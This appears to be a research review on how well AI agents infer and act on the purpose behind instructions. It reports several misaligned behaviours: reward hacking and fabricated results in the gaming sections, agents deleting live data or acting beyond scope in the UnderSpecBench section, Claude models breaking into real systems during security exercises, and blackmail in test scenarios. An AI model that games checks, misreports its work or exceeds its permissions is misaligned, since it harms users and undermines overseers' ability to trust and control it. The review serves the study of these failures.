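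Models can recognise a judge's method better than they can apply it. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three people with legal training label the philosophy behind 220 US Supreme Court opinions, using fourteen scales such as natural law versus legal positivism. The three labellers agreed with one another 69% of the time, and the best models agreed with them about as often.

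Zheng and colleagues then gave ten models a description of a judge's philosophy, without the name, and asked how that judge would decide a case. The models were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% they would get by ignoring the description. They were right 83% of the time when the judge had written the Court's opinion, but only 41% when the judge had dissented. Without any description, their answers matched the Court's decision 91% of the time, perhaps partly because they had memorized the cases. The descriptions changed many of their answers, but the models still often failed to match a dissenting judge's decision.

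The strength of the textualist argument depends on who wrote the instructions. One person probably wrote the workshop's note, for one main reason, and an unsure reader may be able to ask them what they meant. The principles developers give models can be more like statutes. In a project described by He and colleagues, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for an AI system. One proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that it should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The developers filtered out many of the conflicts, but some remained in the final list. A model that looks for the purpose behind such a document may take sides among the people who wrote it.

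## How well do AI agents fill in what an instruction leaves out?

An online shop's checkout keeps timing out, so the owner tells a coding agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". If the agent does exactly that, some customers will pay twice, because the shop's request logs show that payments that time out have usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost. The owner wants one charge per order, but didn't say so because they didn't know the payments were going through.

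*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) uses this example to introduce TiGanEval, a benchmark that tests whether agents can infer what an instruction leaves out. The *stated requirements* are what the instruction asks for, here a retry. The *true requirements* are everything the finished work has to do, which here includes charging each order exactly once. The *inferred requirements* are the agent's estimate of the true ones. A literal agent's estimate never goes beyond the instruction. Liu and colleagues think an agent should instead treat the instruction as evidence, much as inverse reward design treats a reward function, and revise its estimate as it reads files and runs experiments.

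Incomplete instructions seem to be common in real work. Liu and colleagues examined 100 conversations between users and coding agents, and in 56% of them the opening instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Annotators judged that the agents could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later, for instance from an earlier error message. For the rest, an agent would have had to ask or wait to be told.

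### Full, partial and literal

TiGanEval has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, such as planning a machine learning experiment. Each task has five true requirements that a program can check. The incomplete version of the instruction covers at most two of them, and none in 39% of the tasks. It may also include the owner's mistaken theory of what is wrong. But an agent can work out every missing requirement from the project's code, its records or experiments.

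In one task, an owner called Marek wants a nightly check that each service still has the settings his team declared for it. He complains that the old script once reported a change in every service only because the computers had listed their settings in a different order, which implies that the new check should ignore order. He doesn't mention that a problem lasting several nights should remain a single entry, or that deleting a declaration should also delete its entries. An agent can discover both requirements by replaying recorded runs, which serve the same purpose as the airflow log beside the workshop's note.

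Liu and colleagues compared three conditions. In the *full* condition, the instruction states all five requirements. In the *partial* condition, the agent gets the incomplete instruction and a prompt telling it to treat the owner's messages as evidence and to inspect the project. In the *literal* condition, it gets the same incomplete instruction, but the prompt tells it to do only what the owner asks and forbids it to infer anything more. The *score* is the share of requirements the work meets, and *success* means meeting all five. These are the results at the first submission, in percent:

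| Model | Score, full | Score, partial | Score, literal | Success, full | Success, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 88.8 | 48.8 | 31.9 | 64.1 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 91.9 | 50.6 | 28.1 | 68.8 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 84.1 | 41.6 | 25.9 | 60.9 | 3.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 92.2 | 68.8 | 34.7 | 75.0 | 21.9 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 94.1 | 69.4 | 47.5 | 81.3 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.4 | 66.3 | 50.3 | 81.3 | 25.0 |
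| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.1 | 58.4 | 41.6 | 78.1 | 10.9 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 94.4 | 55.3 | 30.6 | 82.8 | 18.8 |

Success rates for all eight models fell by 53 to 67 points when the instruction was incomplete. The prompt had told them to look beyond the owner's words, so sticking too closely to the wording can't be the whole explanation. Four other, smaller models mostly failed even with full instructions.

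Prompting agents to treat the instruction as evidence raised the score by about 16 to 34 points over the literal condition. This probably overstates how much such a prompt would help in practice, because the literal agents were told not to infer anything. Liu and colleagues did not test an ordinary prompt that neither encouraged nor forbade inference, or any Claude or Gemini models. They also didn't test people, so it is hard to say how many of the missing requirements a good engineer would have found.

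### Ability to infer and ability to do the work

An agent that fails a task may have misunderstood what the owner needed, or it may have understood but been unable to build it. Scores with full instructions help to separate these explanations. GPT-5.6-Terra and Kimi-K3 scored 91.9 and 92.2 with full instructions, so they were about equally good at the work once they knew what it was, but Kimi-K3 was 18 points ahead with partial instructions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and MiMo-v2.6-Flash tied at 94.4 with full instructions, but DeepSeek was 11 points ahead with partial ones.

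An 18-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. When Liu and colleagues ran the whole test three times with two of the models, partial scores typically varied by less than 3 points. But Kimi-K3 also led Terra by almost 7 points in the literal condition, where neither was supposed to infer anything. Some of its advantage may therefore come from skills other than inference, such as navigating a project.

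With partial instructions, the eight models kept 56% to 81% of their full score on software tasks, but only 30% to 66% on research tasks. Liu and colleagues explain that software that misses a requirement usually goes visibly wrong when the agent runs it. A research plan with the wrong range of values or a missing control runs without errors, so the agent has to notice the problem by reading the records.

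TiGanEval measures how well agents recover what a purpose requires, which is closer to intent-following than to knowing the purpose. It doesn't show whether the agents understood why the owner wanted the work. An agent could find the rule about single entries by noticing a pattern in the recorded runs, without considering that a night-shift operator has to work through the list every morning.

### Evidence that agents saw and didn't use

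Liu and colleagues studied 100 failed runs with partial instructions and gave each one a main cause:

| Main cause of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Made up a rule and kept it in place of the one the project documents | 25 |
| Replayed a record that showed the fault, but never fixed it | 21 |
| Fixed the case the owner reported, but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| Followed the owner's mistaken theory despite contrary records | 10 |
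| Never ran the experiment that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| Broke something that had worked | 4 |
| Broke down, for example by repeating the same command | 24 |

More than half of the breakdowns came from the small models. In most of the other failed runs, the agent mishandled evidence, and in at least 21 of these, the evidence had appeared in the output of the agent's own test.

In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in agents that operate everyday apps. In their example, a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the cart already holds three other things from earlier browsing. A careless agent orders everything in the cart. The researchers examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini in a set of simulated apps. In 11, the agent had never gathered the information it needed, and in 10 it had received the information and acted against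 it. In a simulated household, the figures were 8 and 20 out of 30.

Their remedy is a second agent that runs before any action that would change something. It searches the earlier results for relevant facts, looks up missing ones, and blocks the action if any of these facts conflict with it. On the harder app tasks, adding this agent raised GPT-5-mini's completion rate from 42.0% to 62.6%.

Planning ahead didn't have the same effect in TiGanEval. Liu and colleagues gave three models a plan mode, in which the agent could only read, experiment and ask questions until it had written a plan. None of the three succeeded more often. Kimi-K3's score fell from 68.8 to 55.3 and DeepSeek's from 66.3 to 55.0, while GPT-5.6-Luna's rose by 4 points. The agents often stopped exploring too early and carried out a plan that covered only part of the job. Checking before each action may work better because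 the agent has already chosen the specific action it will take, but the two methods have not been compared on the same tasks.

Complaints from the owner helped more than planning, but agents still missed some requirements. After each unsuccessful submission, a simulated owner described one problem they had noticed while using the work, such as a double charge. The agent could then try again, up to four submissions in all. The eight models fixed 45% of the reported problems at the next attempt and another 15% at the one after. The owner reports only a symptom, so the agent still has to infer the rule. On Marek's task, GPT-5.6-Luna met one requirement at first and all five by its fourth attempt, including one that no complaint had mentioned. GPT-5.6-Sol met two at first and never met a third. It removed the duplicate entries Marek had complained about but missed another symptom of the same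 fault.

### Agents that infer too much

An agent can also go wrong by being too sure of what somebody meant. In 2026, an agent working for PocketOS was reportedly supposed to change only a test system, but it deleted the company's live database and backups. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* as a reason for building UnderSpecBench, which measures how often agents do more than the user wanted.

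The benchmark has 69 kinds of maintenance task for software systems, such as deleting old branches of a project or restarting a service. Each task has 32 versions of its instruction, while the system and the correct action stay the same. The versions differ along three axes:

- **Intent clarity** is how plainly the user says what to do, with four levels.
- **Target certainty** is how exactly the user identifies the object, with four levels from a full name to something like "the old one", which fits several objects.
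- **Blast radius** is how far the damage from a mistake would spread, with two levels: a contained system and a shared or live one.

A *wrong-target* outcome means that the agent changed an object the user did not mean. An *over-scope* outcome means that it went further than necessary, for instance by using a command that deletes more than the task calls for. A run can have both faults, and a *safe success* has neither. When agents did act, the vaguest instructions had these effects:

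| From the clearest to the vaguest or riskiest level | Safe success | Wrong target | Over-scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent clarity | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Target certainty | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Blast radius | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a model and the program that runs it, and nobody had to approve the agents' actions. Depending on the combination, the agent overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted, or 27% to 46% of all runs. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the first range as shares of all runs.) The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, which are smaller or older than the best available, so stronger models might do better.

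A vague target did the most damage because understanding the purpose of an instruction doesn't show which of three old branches somebody meant. The agents usually picked a plausible one. The results for blast radius are more worrying, because agents acted about as often on shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as on contained ones (65.5%). They evidently didn't adjust for the harm a mistake could do, whereas the newcomer in the workshop needed more confidence to skip a cleaning than to add one, because wrongly skipping one would be worse.

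Acting on a guess without checking it causes the faults in both UnderSpecBench and TiGanEval, although the faults seem opposite. An agent does this when it invents a rule for Marek's nightly check, and also when it deletes the wrong branch. A prompt that only told agents to infer more might therefore improve their TiGanEval scores but make them more dangerous on live systems.

### A helpful speaker and a literal one

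How much to infer also depends on who is giving the instruction. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models learn how much to infer from each speaker. A model builds structures from coloured blocks by following instructions from two speakers, who both sometimes leave out a colour or a number. For example, a speaker might say "stack three red blocks" and then ask for a second stack without giving its height. The missing detail always matches the previous structure when the speaker is Pragmatic Pia, but in only 4 of the 12 incomplete instructions when the speaker is Literal Lisa. The model sees the correct structure after each attempt, so it can learn the difference.

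GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 filled in the expected detail in Pia's incomplete instructions 89% to 98% of the time. On a scale of 1 to 4, GPT-5.1 rated its confidence 0.6 points lower for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's, Gemini 0.28 points lower and Claude 0.1 points lower. Their ratings did not drop for Lisa's complete instructions, which suggests they treated what she said as reliable but not what she left out.

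In a second experiment, the models could ask one question per structure. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question cost 5. If a model's guess is right with probability p, guessing earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average. Asking earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, provided the model then builds correctly. So it should ask when

20p − 10 < 5, or p < 0.75

With Pia, p is close to 1, so asking questions wastes points. With Lisa, assuming that the detail matches gives p = 4/12, or about 0.33, so guessing loses more than 3 points on average. An ideal player would soon stop asking Pia questions and would ask Lisa about every incomplete instruction.

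| Model | Questions to Pia (12 incomplete instructions) | Questions to Lisa (12 incomplete instructions) | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 had lost the most confidence in Lisa but never asked her a question. Gemini asked both Lisa and Pia about nearly everything. In an earlier version of the experiment, the people who asked any questions did so in 27.5% of trials with Pia and 37.1% with Lisa, even though nobody answered them. The models could detect an unreliable speaker but barely used that information. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) similarly reports that the models tested represent a sender's intent more reliably than they act on it.

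### Inferring the goal and choosing the action

In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) scored both steps in the same systems. *Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what somebody else believes and wants. In their task, a simulated person walks through a small grid of locked doors toward a gem and asks an agent for help. In one scenario, the person stops by a red door and says, "Give me a red key for this door?" A second red door also blocks the way to the gem, so a helpful agent would bring two keys.

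Each model tried 20 such scenarios with two prompts. One prompt contained two walkthroughs, and the other contained seven worked examples of the reasoning and extra rules. For comparison, 52 students tried ten scenarios each.

| | Inferred the person's goal | Share of actions that were the best ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% → 85% | 55.0% → 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% → 80% | 73.5% → 73.5% |
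| Gemma-3-27B | 5% → 30% | 30.4% → 51.3% |
| Students | 80.4% | 86.2% |

*(The arrows show the change from the walkthroughs to the worked examples.)*

GPT-4o and Gemma improved at both steps, as one would expect if a better idea of the goal leads to better actions. But the second prompt also told the models to check the grid and take short routes, which would improve their actions directly. DeepSeek-R1 inferred more goals without acting better. With the two red doors, it fetched the nearest key and wrongly claimed that walls blocked the way to the other. Its improvement amounted to only four scenarios and was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that a model can get better at inferring goals without getting better at acting on them. All three models are now old.

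### When to infer, look around or ask

The rule from the block game applies more widely. If a wrong guess is worse than a right one by L, and a question costs c, an agent should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

In the game, L is 20 and c is 5, which gives the same threshold of 0.75. For an agent about to delete something from a live system, L may be thousands of times c, so even a 1% chance of being wrong justifies a question. When an agent is choosing a chart colour that the user can quickly change, a guess will usually do. The agent can also state its assumption and carry on, which *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) counts separately from asking and from failing to notice the gap. The user can then correct a wrong guess, as long as the agent hasn't yet done anything irreversible.

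The rule assumes that the person knows the answer. The shop's owner didn't know that timed-out payments had gone through, and in TiGanEval the simulated owner is supposed to reply "I do not know" to questions like that, so the agent has to look in the logs. With "the old branch", the agent can search and still find three branches that fit, so it has to ask. Looking normally takes less effort than asking and should come first, but it only helps if somebody has left evidence.

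Exploring its environment also helps an agent discover what to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five facts in each, which an agent could neither find nor guess. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining quick. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61% of the missing facts when it could explore the database, but only 11% with the instruction alone.

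The models did badly even with a tool for asking questions. Given every fact, the four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the programming tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for the missing facts, the best results were 39.3% on the database tasks and 9.4% on the programming tasks. GPT-5.4 asked about less than a quarter of the missing facts in the database tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about more of them, but nearly two thirds of its questions there were irrelevant. An agent that misses even one fact out of four fails the task.

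People seem to be better than current models at asking what a user wants, although not necessarily at inferring it from the answers. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this with an assistant that questions a simulated shopper, who starts with a vague request, and then picks the intended product out of 15. With five products and 50 participants, people chose correctly 48% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the best of 14 models and about 25% for the typical one. When the models instead read the conversations people had with the shopper, the typical model reached 49.5%.

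How often an agent asks for clarification also depends on the program that runs the model. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex program, but in only 10.5% in another program, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex makes asking an obvious option. *AM-Bench* (2026) uses 48 tasks to study how models and these programs interact. Training can also help. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions together, it was right about whether to ask 84% of the time.

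The writer of an instruction can spare an agent much of this trouble by naming the exact object. Giving the reason as well would help with cases the writer has not foreseen. If the instruction had been "Retry failed payments, but never charge an order twice," the shop's agent would not have had to discover the problem in the logs.

### Has anyone tested both abilities in the same models?

The most direct way to find out whether models that infer purposes better also follow intent better would be to ask many models what unfamiliar artifacts were made for and have the same models carry out incomplete instructions. A search of research preprints from mid-2024 onward found no such study, though it could have missed older work or papers published only in journals.

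Several studies cover part of the comparison. Heesch and colleagues asked models to infer what products were for, but didn't measure how well the same models followed instructions. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026) tests people rather than models, using a game in which some players design objects and others infer their hidden functions. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) counts a model as understanding an intent if it responds equally well to different wordings of the same request. By that definition, a model could pass even if it cleaned the filter only on Mondays, however the note was worded.

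Dai and colleagues compared how well 14 models identified what a user wanted with how well they did the work when fully instructed. Ability to do the work accounted for 43% of the differences in how well models identified what users wanted on professional tasks, and 50% on computer tasks. Models that were good at identifying what users wanted in one area also tended to be good at it in the others. This suggests a fairly general skill that is partly separate from ability to do the work. But the study didn't test models on artifacts, so it can't show whether a model with this skill would also be better at working out what an artifact is for.

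Combining results from separate studies doesn't fill the gap. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested on both Dai and colleagues' computer tasks and the earlier video questions about which objects in a room work together. Their scores on the video questions were almost the same, but on the computer tasks GPT-5.4 identified what the user wanted 25% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 61%. However, GPT-5.4 was set to reason at length on the video questions and as little as possible on the computer tasks, where it usually stopped asking within two turns. Two models are also too few to establish a correlation, and the video questions are about how people normally use objects rather than why somebody made them.

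## Why do models that know the purpose sometimes not act on it?

A newcomer who has worked out that the workshop's note is meant to keep the filter from clogging may still let it clog. They may clean it on Mondays out of habit without thinking about the second shift. Or they may know it needs another cleaning on Thursday but not bother, because the manager only checks that Monday's box is ticked. Acting on a purpose therefore requires inferring it, using it to choose an action, and caring about it. Here, a model "cares" about a purpose if it still affects the model's choice when something else, such as a higher score, favours a different one, and the word implies nothing about feelings.

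*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible reasons why models' behaviour falls short of what they know about other people's minds. Models may lack the ability to reason about other people, have it but not use it unprompted, or represent the right facts without those facts affecting their actions. Prompts that make models reason about the other person help, which supports the second explanation. Models may apply what they know only when a situation looks like a textbook problem about somebody's beliefs.

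*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) found a similar gap on tasks that all required an external tool. One Qwen model often judged correctly that it needed the tool but then failed to call it. This happened 43 percentage points more often than the reverse mistake. In a version of the model that reasons before answering, the difference was 2 points.

### Intent that doesn't reach the reply

People who share something they made sometimes want criticism and sometimes just want others to be pleased for them. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Alex Kwon tested whether six small open models could tell which the sender wanted. The messages came in pairs that differed only in their opening and ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." One sender was proud of the birdhouse and didn't usually share such things, while the other asked for blunt criticism. A probe read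 each model's activations just before it replied.

In all six models, the probe identified what the sender wanted with an accuracy of 1.00. Kwon checked several simpler explanations:

- **Particular words.** Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of openings and tested it on an eighth. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.48 on the same test, about what guessing would give.
- **The presence of a request.** In another set of messages, both senders asked for something, either criticism or celebration. The probe's best accuracy was above 0.95 in each of four models, compared with 0.69 for counting words.
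- **Stated preferences.** In a harder version, the sender never said what they wanted but mentioned that the object was a birthday present for their mother or was going into a portfolio. The probe scored 0.87 to 0.95, and counting words scored 0.65.

The probe also scored 0.99 on two models that had learned only to predict text, as Andreas's argument would lead one to expect.

The models did less well in their replies. When the sender wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B gave it only 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. Kwon raised this to 98% by *steering* the model, which meant adding to its activations a direction that distinguishes the two intents.

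| Model | Respected the wish for recognition | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The last three models had little or no gap, and steering made no clear difference to them. So the gap is not a general feature of language models, or even of small ones. In Qwen2.5-3B, a prompt stating the sender's wish worked about as well as steering, at 93%. A vaguer prompt to consider what the person was looking for lowered the figure to 45%, apparently because the model interpreted it as encouragement to help.

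Steering is a better test than probing of whether a model uses such information, although Kwon's results leave some doubt. Steering failed at the layer where the probe first read the intent perfectly, and Kwon had to search for a later layer where it worked. On Qwen2.5-3B, the learned direction changed the model's behaviour only slightly more than the best of 48 random directions did (by 14 replies out of 24, compared with 13). Steering also stopped both smaller Qwen models from giving most of the criticism that people had asked for. In one of them, the share of replies to those requests that contained feedback fell from 77% to 7%.

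If steering had made the model use the sender's intent, the model should have kept criticising when asked. Kwon argues that steering does more than suppress feedback, because the steering direction is almost unrelated to one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. But the loss of requested criticism suggests that steering is a crude substitute for understanding a request. Steering also failed on a third pair of intents, wanting sympathy and wanting practical help. Random directions changed the replies as much as the learned direction did, even though the probe could still distinguish the two intents fairly well (0.71 to 0.86).

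*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a gap with more serious consequences. A probe on a small Qwen model scored 98.2% at distinguishing hazardous medical cases from harmless ones, while the model's own answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other to get a 53-point gap, but they are not directly comparable, because the probe's score measures how reliably it ranks hazardous cases above harmless ones. According to the paper's title, methods that work on the model's internals could not correct the errors. Kwon's success with birdhouses may therefore not carry over to decisions that matter more.

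### Gaming a task while knowing better

Nothing rewarded the models in Kwon's experiments for ignoring the sender, but in specification gaming an agent can gain something, such as a higher score, by ignoring the author's purpose. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes many cases. In one, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a certain calculation. The program searched the scoring system for the answer that system had already worked out and returned it. It also disabled part of the timing, so that it seemed to take almost no time.

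In older cases of gaming, the system often didn't know what people intended. METR gives the example of a program that exploited a boat-racing game without knowing anything about how people meant the game to work. But o3 knew a good deal about what people want from software. When METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the fast calculation fitted the user's intention, it answered no every time.

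On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its gaming was what the user wanted. METR asked only after o3 had produced the plan, so the answers show that o3 could infer the user's intention, but not that it did so while planning. It may not have used that ability until METR asked.

If so, a reminder should have helped, but telling o3 to solve a task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect. METR tried these and other instructions on one task, running each version 20 times. When the prompt described the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to game it in 14 of the 20 attempts. METR knew of only one case of similar behaviour among the people who had tried its tasks, although they were paid more for higher scores.

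How often models gamed the scoring depended heavily on the task. An early version of o3 gamed it in 0.7% of its runs on one large collection of tasks, but in every run on one task from another collection. METR suggests that models do this more when they can read the whole scoring function, partly because seeing it may give them the idea.

### The part played by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement learning* is training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If gaming the reward works during training, the model becomes more likely to do it again, even if it knows what the designer wanted.

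Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of open models, from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, in eight settings. In one setting, the model has to record sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by recording an invalid one. The later model gamed more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others, which fits the explanation, because much of the training consisted of maths and coding. But some of the earlier models had trouble making progress on the more complicated tasks, so they had less opportunity to game them.

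The same study found that models set to reason longer gamed slightly more often overall. So longer reasoning doesn't reliably make a model do what the author wanted, and may help it find a shortcut.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found a larger difference between two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which had learned mainly from examples, gamed the task in 0.6% of its runs, while R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

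Thaman also made the tasks harder without adding new shortcuts. Gaming increased in all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had never gamed the standard versions, but gamed 1.8% and 1.2% of the hard ones. Increases that small could be chance for any one model, but the overall pattern is clear. An honest solution typically took 23 actions on the hard versions, compared with 12 on the standard ones. The purpose was just as easy to infer in both, so the increase is better explained by the models giving the purpose less weight when honest solutions took more work.

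*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models gamed small simulated worlds they hadn't been trained on, although such models have usually had plenty of reinforcement learning on other tasks. Some behaviour that looked safe in these worlds came from misunderstanding the task, so a low rate of gaming may mean only that a model failed to notice the shortcut.

### How often, and how deliberately?

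Two tests planted shortcuts to see whether newer models would take them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) used 21 text games such as Wordle. The shortcuts included a file containing the solution, a bug in the game's rules and, in two-player games, access to the opponent's instructions. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tables of data and asked them to predict one column. In one kind of task, the training and test data came from the same sources, such as particular devices. An agent could look up each device's earlier values instead of learning a general rule. This improved its test score, but its predictions then failed on new devices.

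Four models took both tests:

| Share of runs with gaming | Text games | Data tasks | Data tasks, with a warning against shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.0% | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | 66.1% | 58.3% |

Among the 12 models that played the text games, GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate and Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest, at 28.5%. On the data tasks, the rate was 57.1% across all seven agents and both versions of the tasks. The warning lowered it by only 6.2 points on average. Kimi's low rate on the data tasks deserves less credit than it seems to, because Kimi recorded no experiments in over half of its runs.

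GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well on one test and badly on the other, probably because the tests count different things as gaming. The judges of the data tasks also counted ordinary attempts to improve the score as gaming if the result failed on new data. Without the warning, the instructions told agents only to get the lowest error, and didn't say that the predictions would have to work for new devices. An agent that used the device's identity could have been reading its instructions too literally rather than disregarding a purpose it knew. This explanation is weaker for the runs with a warning, because the warning specifically mentioned this kind of overlap.

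Roth and colleagues give two reasons to think much of the gaming they observed was deliberate. Some models acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them, and a model that had taken a shortcut in one game almost always took it again in later ones. They concede that an agent might open a file out of curiosity. The instructions did not forbid this, so a model that read the solution may have thought it was allowed to.

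Prasad and colleagues found signs of awareness in at least 88% of the gamed runs for six of the seven agents, but they counted an agent as aware even if it only named the shortcut. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its gamed runs and explicitly questioned whether it was valid in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% of its gamed runs and still submitted the result. Those runs are the study's best evidence of a model knowing what was wrong and continuing.

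Models often describe gaming as good practice. Among the models in Thaman's test that showed their reasoning, 72% of gamed runs included an explicit justification, typically that the shortcut was more efficient. In one run, R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a small model. It made up the evaluation figures and submitted an empty file, reasoning that a valid submission came first when time was short. It is hard to tell whether such a model has misunderstood the purpose or is making excuses, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its choice.

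The models that handed over a single ring were following a developer's instruction. In the gaming studies, nobody told the models to put the score ahead of the author's purpose. They must have either learned to do so in training or taken the score to be the purpose.

### Instructions for a simulation, followed in the real world

An instruction can also lead a model to cause harm when conditions change. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises against fictional targets and had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. The instructions also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise.

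These instructions were being used outside their normal conditions, like the desk lamp under water. Such an exercise is meant to test skills without harming anybody, so signs that a system was real and outside the exercise were a reason to stop. Read literally, though, the instructions still gave the models a target to break into and stated no limits.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that the internet they had reached was simulated. In September, it said it should not have relied so heavily on those statements. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it likely to come from real systems. The model could evidently recognise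 the evidence, but rarely did so during the task.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with changes. At one point in the run, stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model said the system might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, the same as before. Telling the model outright that the system was real stopped it from continuing by the original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

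Reminders also had a short-lived effect. When Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were allowed, the model stopped 90% of the time if the message came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since the message. This resembles the newcomer's first failure, where they know what the note is for but carry on from habit.

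In another case Anthropic studied in depth, an unreleased research model eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. In a further case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue. Its main mistake seems to have been a careless guess about what the instructions allowed, whereas Mythos 5 carried on even when it admitted that the system might be real.

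Anthropic calls the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness. The bias complicates the division into three steps, because an agent's progress on a task can affect what it infers about the task. Mythos 5 was most willing to admit possible harm around the time it settled on its plan, and less willing later. Tools for reading its activations suggested that it sometimes had doubts it didn't express, but Anthropic considers that evidence weak.

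In a simulated reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave on real systems. Anthropic found no single cause in the models' training and has given METR access for an independent investigation.

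### Does it help to give reasons?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what the author wants, or what not to do, but this has mixed results. In the study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, forbidding the specific shortcut reduced gaming in every model except one that rarely gamed anyway. It nearly eliminated false sales, but had less effect on the coding tasks. To forbid a shortcut, the writer also has to know about it in advance. Most of these prompts stated a prohibition without explaining it, so they don't show how well giving a reason would work.

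Developers can also give reasons during training. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave and explains at length why. By contrast, the principles Anthropic published in 2023 were mostly short instructions.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether explanations make a difference. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by misconduct, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Without extra training, it did so 22% of the time on average. They then trained copies of the model on different sets of examples:

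| Extra training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar situations, with good conduct | 15% |
| Similar situations, with good conduct and reasons for it | about 3% |
| A set nearly three times as large, with reasons | about 1% |

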